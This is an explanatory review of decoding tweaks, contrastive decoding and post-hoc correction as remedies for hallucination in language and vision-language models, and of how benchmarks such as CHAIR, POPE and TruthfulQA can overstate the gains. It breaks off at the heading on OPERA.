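# Decoding tweaks, penalties and after-the-fact correction against hallucination in language models, and why they gain little

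## What hallucination is, how a model chooses words, and how the errors are counted

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. They learn to do this from very large collections of text, and what they write reads fluently whether or not it is true. Researchers use the term hallucination for errors such as attributing a novel to the wrong author or mentioning a bench that does not appear in the photograph being captioned. Retraining a model to hallucinate less is expensive, so researchers have proposed many remedies that leave the trained model as it is and act only at the end of the process. Some change the rule for picking the next word, and others rewrite the finished answer. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works on such interventions and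 their foundations; 23 act on the scores from which a model picks its words, and five revise finished claims. How much these remedies achieve is disputed, and part of the dispute is about what to count.

### False, unsupported, or both

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent, grammatical content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes output that contradicts itself. For comparing remedies, it is enough to define a hallucination as output that is false or unsupported by the text or image given to the model. Output can meet one of these conditions without the other, as an example adapted from Huang shows.

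Suppose a user gives a model a newspaper article from 2019 that names Brandt as mayor, and asks who the mayor is today. Doyle has been mayor since 2023, so the answer "Doyle" is factually correct, although nothing in the article supports it. The answer "Brandt" agrees with the article but is factually wrong. If the user had asked who was mayor according to the article, "Brandt" would have been correct.

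Faithfulness means agreement with the supplied source, whether or not the source is true. The answer "Brandt" is therefore faithful even though it is factually wrong, and the correct answer, "Doyle", is unfaithful. Alansari and Luqman also use an older pair of terms for failures of faithfulness. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that is not in the source. Their example of an extrinsic hallucination is an answer that names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be true but is not mentioned in the reference text.

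A remedy that ties the answer more closely to the article makes "Brandt" more likely, so the answer becomes more faithful to the article but less likely to be true. Huang makes this point about a passage that contains a wrong date. A claim that a method "reduces hallucination" is therefore incomplete until its developers say which standard they measured against.

### From scores to words

A model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each step the model takes all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Every token therefore gets a positive probability, and the probabilities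 add up to one. A separate rule, the decoding method, then picks a token. The program appends it to the text and repeats the process.

In answering the mayor question, the model might have written "The mayor is" so far. The figures below are invented and cover a vocabulary of only five tokens.

| Candidate token | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 | After top-p truncation at 0.9 |
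|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | 4 | 63.6% | 86.5% | 42.9% | 66.5% |
| Doyle | 3 | 23.4% | 11.7% | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| unknown | 2 | 8.6% | 1.6% | 15.8% | 9.0% |
| elected | 1 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 0 |
| bridge | 0 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 5.8% | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "Brandt" every time. It is fast and repeatable. Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that longer texts written with this method turn flat and can fall into loops, because each likely token makes the same continuation even more likely.

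Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one for each token, with each piece as long as its token's probability. In the example, "Brandt" covers the line from 0 to 0.636 and "Doyle" covers it from 0.636 to 0.870. A random number of 0.70 produces "Doyle", and over many runs about 23 answers in 100 will begin that way. Sampling can go wrong because tens of thousands of implausible tokens each cover a sliver at the far end of the line. If the slivers add up to 3%, a figure Aboulalaâ uses for illustration, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one implausible token, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

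Temperature is a number by which the program divides all logits before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the probabilities, and one above 1 narrows them. At 0.5, the probability of "Brandt" in the table rises from 64% to 86%. A low temperature strengthens whichever answer already leads, so in this case it makes the false answer more frequent, despite its reputation as the careful setting. The same setting would have helped if "Doyle" had led.

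Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, removes the least likely tokens. The program sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. It then rescales those probabilities and samples from the group. With p at 0.9, "Brandt" and "Doyle" reach only 87%, so the program also keeps "unknown" and drops "elected" and "bridge". An older variant, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens however the probabilities are spread. Temperature is usually applied before truncation, so it affects which tokens are kept. At temperature 2, the first three tokens add up to only 85%, so the program also keeps "elected", which it drops at temperature 1 with the same p.

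Beam search looks more than one token ahead. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, and retains the most probable results. Suppose the most likely token after "Brandt" has a probability of 30%, because the sentence could continue in many ways, and the most likely token after "Doyle" has 90%. The greedy path, through "Brandt", then has a probability of 0.636 × 0.30 = 0.19, and the path through "Doyle" has 0.234 × 0.90 = 0.21. A beam of two keeps both names after the first step and ranks "Doyle" higher after the second. Programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which gives −1.66 for "Brandt" and −1.56 for "Doyle". Every further token lowers the sum, so long texts would score worse than short ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual correction, which is to divide the sum by the length of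 the text raised to a power between 0.6 and 1. Beam search suits tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output. According to Aboulalaâ, developers of conversational systems had largely abandoned it by 2026.

None of these procedures checks who is mayor. The probabilities describe which texts resemble the training data, or in Aboulalaâ's words, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct". Beam search found the right name in the example only because the sentence with that name happened to continue more predictably.

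### Three families of remedy

Contrastive decoding assumes that part of a token's score comes from a source that should not influence it. The program computes two predictions for the same step, one from a normal pass and one from a deliberately weakened pass, and favours tokens that are more probable in the normal pass. Developers can weaken the second pass, for example, by withholding the article, blurring the image, switching off some of the model's components, or reading the prediction from an earlier layer (layers are the successive stages of computation between input and output). If "Brandt" is much more probable with the article than without it, contrasting the two passes raises its probability further. This helps a summariser, but not the user who asks about today's mayor.

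The temperature and truncation settings just described work within a single prediction, and so do penalties. A penalty lowers the logits of certain tokens under some condition, for example when a word has already appeared. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, built a penalty for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that answers questions about images. The penalty depends on 32 attention heads, components that set how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. When those heads direct less than 8% of their weight to the image, the penalty lowers the logit of every word on a list of object names by ten times the shortfall. At 5%, the logit falls by 0.3, which cuts the word's odds against other tokens by about a quarter. Even at 0%, it falls by only 0.8, which cuts the odds by a little over half.

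Post-hoc correction works on the finished draft and leaves the choice of tokens unchanged. A second stage looks for doubtful claims and rewrites or deletes them. Some systems fetch outside evidence. RARR, one of the methods in Huang's review, searches for documents about each claim, checks whether they agree with it and edits the text where they do not. Other systems use only the model itself. In Chain-of-Verification, the model answers checking questions separately from its draft and then revises. If the model's stored knowledge contains only Brandt, the checking answers are likely to contain only Brandt too. Correction has the practical advantage of needing only the text. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) points out that users of closed commercial models cannot freely change the decoding method.

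Critics call these remedies heuristic, or non-causal, meaning that they act on a symptom in the output, such as a suspicious word or a telling pattern of scores, when nobody has established its cause. "Brandt" could get the highest score because the training data stop before 2023, because the data include Doyle's election but the article outweighed it, or because the word "today" had too little influence on the scores. Giving stored knowledge more weight would help in the second case but not in the first. A rule that uses only the score of "Brandt" cannot distinguish these cases.

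DoLa contrasts a model's final layer with an earlier one and favours tokens whose probability grows from layer to layer, on the theory that factual knowledge enters in the later layers. Huang objects that the same growth can reflect a fact, an instruction, or a mistake the model is becoming more confident in. Hashimoto and colleagues measured how much DoLa changes the probabilities on trivia questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. The average entropy (spread) of the next-token distribution fell from 0.13 under greedy decoding to 0.05 under DoLa, meaning the model was surer of its tokens. But its confidence was slightly worse at separating good answers from bad ones, scoring 61.2 under DoLa against 63.0 under greedy decoding, where a perfect ranking scores 100.

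A remedy can work even if nobody knows why. But then the only evidence for it is a comparison of error counts before and after, which depends on what the benchmarks (standard test sets with scoring rules) count as errors.

### What the benchmarks count

Much of the evidence concerns images, because it is relatively easy to check whether a photograph contains a chair. Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the image, and most work on it uses two benchmarks.

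Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which scores captions that a model writes freely. A program picks out every mention of 80 kinds of object, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person, and compares the mentions with human labels and human captions for the same photograph. It then computes two fractions:

- CHAIR-I = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
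- CHAIR-S = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One captioning system described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench in the image. One of the three objects is wrong, so CHAIR-I for that caption is 0.33 and CHAIR-S is 1.

CHAIR does not count objects outside its 80 kinds, or wrong colours, numbers and positions. It also does not penalise omissions, so captions that mention very little are the least likely to be marked wrong. Longer captions raise CHAIR-S almost automatically. If each object mentioned had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 27% of captions with three objects would contain an error, and 57% of captions with eight.

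Real captions behave much like this. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) changed the request from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image". The average length of the original LLaVA's captions rose from 64 to 91, and its CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Sandhu and colleagues kept the request fixed and varied only the maximum length. On the same 400 photographs, the unaltered LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIR-S of 28% at 64 tokens, 36.5% at 80 and 51% at 128. CHAIR-I also rose, from 10.7% to 17.9%, which suggests that the mentions a longer caption adds are less reliable than the early ones.

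Any remedy that shortens captions will therefore look good on CHAIR. Sandhu and colleagues saw this in their own method, which combines the penalty described above with some retraining. It lowered CHAIR-S from 37% to 23%, but the captions shrank from 61 words to 30, and object recall, the share of real objects that the captions mentioned, dropped from 0.78 to 0.70. Part of the gain remained when they imposed the same 64-token limit on both versions, but the treated captions were still much shorter, and the team describes a comparison at equal length as the most important missing control. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) includes object recall among its results because a model can learn to hallucinate less by giving shorter and less useful answers. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) follows another common practice and runs CHAIR twice,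 with limits of 64 and 512 tokens, though captions under the same limit can still differ in length.

Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid the length problem. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. The questions about absent objects come in three levels of difficulty. The random version uses any absent object, the popular version uses objects that are frequent in the whole image collection, and the adversarial version uses objects that often appear with something in the picture, such as a fork where there is a plate. Scoring doesn't require interpreting captions. The results usually include accuracy, precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right), recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"), F1, which combines precision and recall, and the overall share of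 "yes" answers.

In POPE's original tests, LLaVA answered yes to 95% of the random questions and reached an accuracy of 54%. MultiModal-GPT had a recall of 100%, an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 67%, the same scores a program that always prints "yes" would get. When a model is this biased toward yes, a method that only shifts the threshold between yes and no can raise accuracy without the model using any more of the image. POPE also doesn't test attributes, counts or positions, and a good result on it does not show that the model's free descriptions have improved.

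The best-known benchmark for text is *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions built around common misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question is therefore perfectly truthful, so the benchmark scores informativeness separately, and many publications report the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. This combined share can rise even when truthfulness falls. Huang reproduces the DoLa developers' results for LLaMA-33B, a model from 2023, whose combined share rose from 31.7% to 49.1% with DoLa. Informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4% because the model gave far fewer empty answers, but truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, meaning that more answers contained a falsehood.

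FActScore evaluates long answers such as biographies. It splits the text into atomic facts, which are single claims that can be checked individually, looks each one up in a knowledge source, and gives the fraction that the source supports. Saying less can raise this score too. A biography with 20 claims, 14 of them supported, scores 70%. If an editor deletes ten doubtful claims, five wrong and five right, nine of the remaining ten are supported and the score rises to 90%, but the reader loses five true facts. Some later tests of long answers also count the supported facts, which makes this loss visible. The score also depends on the knowledge source, because a true claim missing from it counts as unsupported.

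### Errors per question and errors per answer

The same problem has a simple form when a system may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers at all. Huang separates two error rates that publications often run together, the rate among the answers given and the rate among all questions asked:

errors per question asked = coverage × error rate among answers

In an invented example, a system answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Its developers add a filter that withholds doubtful answers. Coverage drops to 60%, and 25% of the remaining answers are wrong. The error rate per answer has fallen only from 30% to 25%, but errors per question are now 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, which means 15 wrong answers instead of 30. The developers can truthfully say that they have halved the number of hallucinations, although correct answers have also fallen, from 70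 to 45.

Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on the use. Preventing a wrong drug dose may justify withholding many answers, but preventing a wrong film title does not. If the filter left the surviving answers unchanged, it withheld 40 answers, of which 15 were wrong and 25 right. Withholding 40 answers at random would on average have removed 12 wrong answers and 28 right ones, so the filter's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones accounts for three of the 15 errors removed.

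## The inventors' own tests of contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding methods weaken the second pass in different ways, but nearly all of them combine the two passes with the same formula. Huang writes the score of a candidate token *w* as

score(*w*) = *a* · log p_normal(*w*) − *b* · log p_weakened(*w*)

where *a* and *b* are weights that the developers choose. A token scores well if it is probable in the normal pass and improbable in the weakened one. The arithmetic matters for reading the test results, because it has side effects that can raise a benchmark score by themselves.

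### The score and its cut-off

When *a* and *b* are both 1, the score is the logarithm of a ratio. A token that is eight times as probable in the normal pass gets the same score whether its probability rose from 5% to 40% or from 0.001% to 0.008%. This is risky because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens with tiny probabilities whose ratios mean very little. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) contrasted a large language model with a small one. In one of their examples, the large model gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion and the small model gave it about eight in a hundred trillion, so it outscored every sensible candidate.

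To exclude such tokens, Li and colleagues added a plausibility cut-off, which most later methods copied:

keep *w* only if p_normal(*w*) ≥ β · max p_normal

At the usual setting of β = 0.1, a token remains a candidate only if its probability in the normal pass is at least a tenth of the most likely token's.

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates contrast with a model that has to name the capital of Washington State. The right answer is Olympia, but Seattle is a plausible mistake. The table below uses invented figures. The normal pass is the model's final layer, and the weakened pass is an earlier one.

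| Candidate | Final layer | Early layer | Log of the ratio | Survives the cut-off at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.12 | yes |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 | yes |
| a stray token | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 4.6 | no |

Greedy decoding from the final layer would produce "Seattle". The contrast alone would produce the stray token, which has by far the highest ratio. The cut-off removes that token with a threshold of 0.045, leaving "Olympia" to win with 88% of the probability after softmax.

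Other developers write the formula with logits:

softmax[(1 + α) · logit_normal − α · logit_weakened]

The logarithm of a probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in the pass. The logit form is therefore the general score with *a* = 1 + α and *b* = α, and setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding. With α at 1, each token's weight is the square of its normal probability divided by its weakened probability. In the example, the weights are 0.51 for "Seattle", 3.2 for "Olympia" and 0.1 for the stray token. "Olympia" now has the highest weight even without the cut-off, because the normal pass counts for more.

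The logit form also sharpens the distribution. If the weakened pass gave every token the same logit, subtracting it would change nothing, and the formula would only multiply the normal logits by 1 + α. With α at 1, that has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. The cut-off narrows the choice further by removing tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. Once the top token has more than about 91%, the others share less than 9%, so they all fall below the cut-off and sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding.

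Neither side effect matters in a comparison with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. In a comparison with ordinary sampling, both can produce a gain even if the contrast contributes nothing. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) later tested this possibility in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* by applying the cut-off alone.

The cut-off also protects easy choices. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the word "unicorn" consisted of two tokens, and after the first, both models gave the second a probability of about 99%. Its log-ratio was therefore close to zero, lower than that of many wrong tokens, but the cut-off removes all of those. The cut-off doesn't help when the model is right but less certain. Suppose the final layer gives "Olympia" 0.60 and "Seattle" 0.20, while an early layer gave them 0.55 and 0.05. Both names survive the cut-off, and their log-ratios are 0.09 and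 1.39, so "Seattle" wins although the final layer gives "Olympia" three times the probability. The logit form with α at 1 also picks "Seattle", with a weight of 0.80 against 0.65 for "Olympia". The score favors tokens whose probability grows between the weakened pass and the full one, and an answer that was already likely in the weakened pass has little room to grow.

Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe a related failure in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*. In their example, the final layer assigns too little probability to the right answer, "Arizona", and contrasting that layer with a lower one can produce "Florida".

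### What each method weakens

For the weakened pass, Li and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family, because small models repeat themselves and lose the topic more often. They paired OPT-13B, an open model from 2022, with OPT-125M, which is about a hundredth the size, and limited how much of the preceding text the small model could use. Human evaluators preferred the resulting continuations for coherence 2.6 times as often as those from top-p sampling. The tests covered fluency and coherence in news, encyclopedia and story texts, but did not measure hallucination.

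Chuang and colleagues later tried the same approach on TruthfulQA, using LLaMA-7B as the weaker model to contrast with larger LLaMA models. For LLaMA-33B, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.5% to 81.5%. But the share of "I have no comment" replies also rose, from 38.1% to 62.7%, and the score on school mathematics problems fell from 33.8% to 28.4%. They explain the extra "no comment" replies by saying that the larger model follows instructions better and the prompt mentions "I have no comment" as a possible reply. The contrast amplified that difference between the models along with any difference in knowledge.

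Context-aware decoding runs the same model twice, with and without the supplied text. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a text listing Argentina's World Cup victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many the country had won. The model still answered "Two", in line with its older training data. Without the text, "Two" is even more probable, so subtracting the scores from that pass lowers "Two" relative to "Three". M3ID, listed among the image methods in *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), applies the same idea by leaving out the image.

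DoLa takes both predictions from a single run of one model. Normally only the final layer's output is converted into logits. DoLa also converts an earlier layer's output and subtracts the resulting prediction, with *a* and *b* both at 1. At every token, it picks the candidate layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's. Chuang and colleagues justify this with an analysis of LLaMA-7B answering a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. The prediction was still changing in the last layers when the model produced "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but it had settled by the middle layers for words such as "was" and "the". Because it needs no second run, DoLa slowed generation by only 1% to 8%.

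SLED also works with layers, and according to Huang it adjusts the logits based on how they change across them. DeCoRe uses the final layer in both passes but in one of them masks retrieval heads, the attention heads that give the model access to earlier parts of the text. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that DeCoRe adjusts the strength of the contrast based on how uncertain the model is.

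For images, the best-known method is visual contrastive decoding (VCD). *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the image for the weakened pass. Its example is a photograph of a black banana. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell and the model shifted toward "yellow" and "green", the colours that bananas usually have in text. Subtracting the noisy prediction should therefore remove what the model would guess without a clear image.

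Instruction contrastive decoding changes the instruction and leaves the image intact. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, put a misleading role in front of the question, such as "You are a confused object detector". They feed this version to the component that combines the question with the image. They abbreviate the method to ICD, but Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, use the same letters for induce-then-contrast decoding, a text method that contrasts the model with a weaker version induced to hallucinate.

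Self-introspective decoding (SID) prunes image tokens, the pieces into which the model divides a picture. Its weakened pass keeps only a small set that the early layers paid little attention to. According to Yin and colleagues, the motivation is that disturbing the whole input adds so much noise that the weakened pass may not produce useful hallucinations.

All these methods assume that the weakened pass makes mostly the errors that the normal pass is at risk of making. The developers of the image methods checked part of this assumption. Leng and colleagues found that noise made models more likely to name objects that are frequent in the training images, or that often appear alongside something in the picture. Wang and colleagues found the same for their role prefixes. However, prefixes meant to increase the model's confidence also made it hallucinate more, so the effect did not depend on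 telling the model that it was confused. Huang points out that a weakened pass can also lose ordinary language ability together with the unwanted bias, in which case the contrast amplifies whatever was lost.

### Results with a supplied passage

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on eight models from the OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 families, all released by early 2023. For news summaries, they compared it with top-p sampling at 0.9 and measured agreement with the article using FactKB, an automatic scorer. LLaMA-30B's score on one collection rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The abstract of *Trusting Your Evidence* reports this 11-point rise as a 14.3% gain, which is the relative increase. On a second collection, whose one-sentence summaries are harder to keep faithful, the score rose from 47.7 to 66.4. FLAN-T5-11B, which was trained to follow instructions, gained less, rising from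 90.4 to 93.1 on the first collection and from 29.8 to 35.0 on the second.

Since the baseline was sampling, part of these gains could come from sharpening. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries, which by itself effectively lowers the temperature to 0.67. They did not report scores for plain sampling at that temperature.

Their other tests avoid this problem because the baseline was greedy decoding. In NQ-Swap, the model answers a question from a document in which a random name of the same kind replaces the correct answer, and it scores a point for repeating that name. LLaMA-30B did so for 9.6% of the questions with greedy decoding and for 37.7% with context-aware decoding. In MemoTrap, the model must give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending, for example "Better late than" followed by "early". The weakened pass omits this instruction. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's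 score from 25.8% to 50.6%.

These effects are large, and neither sharpening nor the narrowing of choices can explain them, so they are good evidence that the contrast makes a model rely more on what it has been given. In OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the gain on both conflict tests grew with model size.

But the room for improvement depends on how the developers trained the model, and context-aware decoding helped most where the model had made little use of the passage. FLAN-T5-11B already repeated the planted name for 73.0% of the NQ-Swap questions, and the method raised this to 77.1%. On the same kind of questions with the original, correct documents, the method lowered FLAN-T5's score from 85.5% to 82.5% but raised LLaMA-30B's from 23.8% to 34.0%. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to FLAN-T5's training, which had included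 this dataset.

### DoLa on TruthfulQA

Chuang and colleagues evaluated DoLa on four LLaMA models from 2023, again with greedy decoding as the baseline for TruthfulQA. They trained a version of GPT-3 to rate each answer for truthfulness and informativeness. The last column below shows the proportion of informative answers that were truthful, which is the share of answers with both qualities divided by the share that were informative.

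| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both | True among informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1% | 96.3 → 98.3% | 26.9 → 40.8% | 28 → 42% |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8% | 93.6 → 94.9% | 32.4 → 44.6% | 35 → 47% |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4% | 69.0 → 92.4% | 31.7 → 49.1% | 46 → 53% |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3% | 84.5 → 94.7% | 34.8 → 49.2% | 41 → 52% |

*DoLa* describes the gain in truthfulness as consistent, but its results table shows that LLaMA-33B became less truthful. The number of the model's answers containing a falsehood rose from about 306 to about 356 on TruthfulQA's 817 questions.

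LLaMA-33B replied "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions under greedy decoding and 8.2% with DoLa. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the unaltered model had no comment, which counts as truthful. With DoLa it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the rating model rated false but informative. If the share of informative answers that were true had stayed at 46%, the rise in informativeness alone would have accounted for about 11 of the 17 points gained in the combined score.

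The remaining points come from LLaMA-33B's informative answers, a somewhat higher proportion of which were true. But the model made more errors per question asked, because it now answered many questions it had previously left unanswered. The new answers may also have been to easier questions than the old ones, so the higher proportion does not prove that DoLa corrected any particular answer.

The clearest evidence in DoLa's favour comes from the two smallest models, which rarely declined to answer in the first place. Their truthfulness rose by 10 to 12 points. In one published example, LLaMA-33B was asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. It gave the popular answer, 4 July 1776, under greedy decoding, and the correct date, 2 August 1776, with DoLa.

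The pattern seen with LLaMA-33B recurred with a later method that also uses changes between layers. Wu and colleagues follow each token's probability through the upper layers and favour tokens whose probability rises sharply. With Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 40.8% under greedy decoding to 62.1%. Informativeness rose from 66.8% to 88.9%, while truthfulness fell from 73.6% to 70.8%. Truthfulness rose by 5 to 9 points with three sizes of Llama 2 and with Mistral-7B. Qwen, the exception, had often declined to comment, as LLaMA-33B had. But Mistral declined in 26% of cases and still improved, so frequent refusals do not always lead to a loss of truthfulness.

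### Results on images

Leng and colleagues tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP, three open models from 2023. They compared it with direct sampling, which draws from the whole vocabulary. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, VCD raised accuracy in all 27 combinations of model, image collection and POPE difficulty level, and it raised F1 by up to 7.4 points.

POPE has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects, so the published accuracy and recall are enough to calculate how often each model's answer was "yes" when the object was absent. This rate directly measures object hallucination. The table gives the results for photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday scenes.

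| Model and POPE version | Accuracy | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when the object is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 83.3 → 87.7% | 72.8 → 83.3% | 6.2 → 7.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 79.0 → 80.9% | 72.8 → 83.3% | 14.8 → 21.5% |
| Qwen-VL, random | 84.7 → 88.6% | 72.8 → 81.9% | 3.4 → 4.7% |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 82.3 → 84.3% | 72.6 → 82.1% | 8.1 → 13.5% |
| InstructBLIP, random | 80.7 → 84.5% | 79.2 → 79.3% | 17.8 → 10.3% |
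| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 75.8 → 79.6% | 79.0 → 79.4% | 27.4 → 20.3% |

By the same calculation, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL affirmed absent objects more often with VCD in all nine combinations of image collection and difficulty. Their accuracy improved because they overlooked fewer objects that were present. Leng and colleagues mention that recall drove these gains and present it as a better ability to detect objects. The higher recall is a real benefit if it reflects better use of the image, but a general tendency to answer yes more often would produce the same pattern. By contrast, InstructBLIP's false affirmations fell in all nine combinations, while its recall hardly changed or rose slightly.

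In a smaller test of open-ended descriptions, GPT-4V, a commercial model from OpenAI, rated answers to 60 questions about 24 images on a ten-point scale. With contrastive decoding, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy score rose from 3.23 to 4.15 and its detail score from 3.54 to 3.85, so the improvement did not come from saying less. However, the test used few images, and the baseline was again sampling.

Wang and colleagues report larger gains for instruction contrastive decoding. On the random MSCOCO questions, InstructBLIP's accuracy was 80.7% with default decoding, 84.5% with VCD and 86.4% with their method. The rate of false affirmations, calculated as above, fell from 18% to about 8%. Their default InstructBLIP figures for these photographs are identical to those Leng and colleagues published for direct sampling, so this comparison has the same weakness. For MiniGPT-4, another model from 2023, accuracy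 rose from 67.0% to 73.5%.

*Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) includes results for its method, SID, with both sampling and greedy decoding, and the gain depends heavily on which is used. On the random questions, adding SID to sampling raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 84.8% to 88.9%. Greedy decoding alone scored 88.8%, and adding SID raised that only to 89.5%. VCD with greedy decoding scored 87.0%, lower than greedy decoding alone.

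SID keeps more of its gain on the adversarial questions, which are the hardest. It raised accuracy there from 76.0% to 82.5% with sampling, and from 79.1% to 83.2% with greedy decoding. A change of sampling method cannot explain the four-point gain over greedy decoding, so something in the method improved the answers. VCD was again less accurate than greedy decoding, at 78.1%, though on the popular questions it was slightly more accurate, at 83.5% against 82.8%.

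### What a comparison by the inventors can establish

A before-and-after test measures the combined effect of everything the developers changed. The modified model usually includes the contrast, the cut-off and settings chosen for the task. DoLa also includes a penalty on repeated words, because Chuang and colleagues noticed that the contrast sometimes made the model repeat earlier sentences. A higher score shows that this combination did better than the chosen baseline on the chosen measure. Finding out which part was responsible requires removing or replacing the parts one by one.

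Chuang and colleagues ran two informative checks themselves. In the first, they selected the early layer at random. On FACTOR, a benchmark in which a model has to pick the true continuation of a passage from four options, LLaMA-13B scored 61.1% on news texts without contrast, 62.5% with DoLa and only 53.8% with random layers. The choice of layer clearly matters for that model. LLaMA-7B, however, scored 58.3% without contrast, 62.0% with DoLa and 60.0% with random layers, so random layers produced almost half of DoLa's gain.

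The second check uses a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model gives to the true options. DoLa raised this score for LLaMA-7B from 40.6 to 63.8, but its developers had left out the last softmax because they found that this improved the results. With the softmax, the score was 52.2, so half of the published gain depended on a detail of the calculation unrelated to factual knowledge in the layers. On the stricter measure, which counts only whether the best-scoring option is true, LLaMA-7B gained 6.6 points, the 13B and 65B models each gained less than one point, and LLaMA-33B lost 1.2 points.

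Chuang and colleagues also tested DoLa on GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. DoLa lowered the model's FACTOR score on news from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They suspect that small models store too little factual knowledge for their layers to differ usefully.

### When the passage is wrong

The tests of context-aware decoding score answers by their agreement with the passage. As the example of the mayor showed, that is a poor standard for a factual question when the passage is wrong, and the contrast can turn a slight preference for the wrong answer into a strong one. Suppose an article dates an event to 1943 when it happened in 1945. With the article, the model gives 1943 a probability of 0.50 and 1945 a probability of 0.40. Without it, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.60. Greedy decoding with the article repeats the error, but sampling would still produce the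 right year in four out of ten answers. Context-aware decoding with α at 1 gives 1943 a weight of 5 and 1945 a weight of 0.27, so the wrong year gets about 95% of the probability that the two share.

The formula cannot distinguish a passage that corrects the model's outdated knowledge from one that contradicts its accurate knowledge, because both cause the same change in probability. On NQ-Swap, context-aware decoding made LLaMA-30B's faithfulness score almost four times as high, but every point it gained was an answer that repeated a planted name, so about 28 more answers in every 100 repeated a falsehood.

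Huang recommends testing such methods with correct passages, misleading passages and passages without the answer. Shi and colleagues used the first two kinds and scored both by whether the answer matched the document. That scoring suits a system whose operators have already checked the documents. In a search assistant that reads whatever pages it finds, the benefit of stronger contrast depends on how often those pages are right.

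## The inventors' own tests of penalties and sampling settings

Contrastive methods compute a second prediction to identify suspect tokens. Hallucination penalties rely on a measurable pattern that their developers have seen alongside hallucinations. General settings such as temperature or the repetition penalty use no such signal and apply to true and false statements alike.

### How OPERA works

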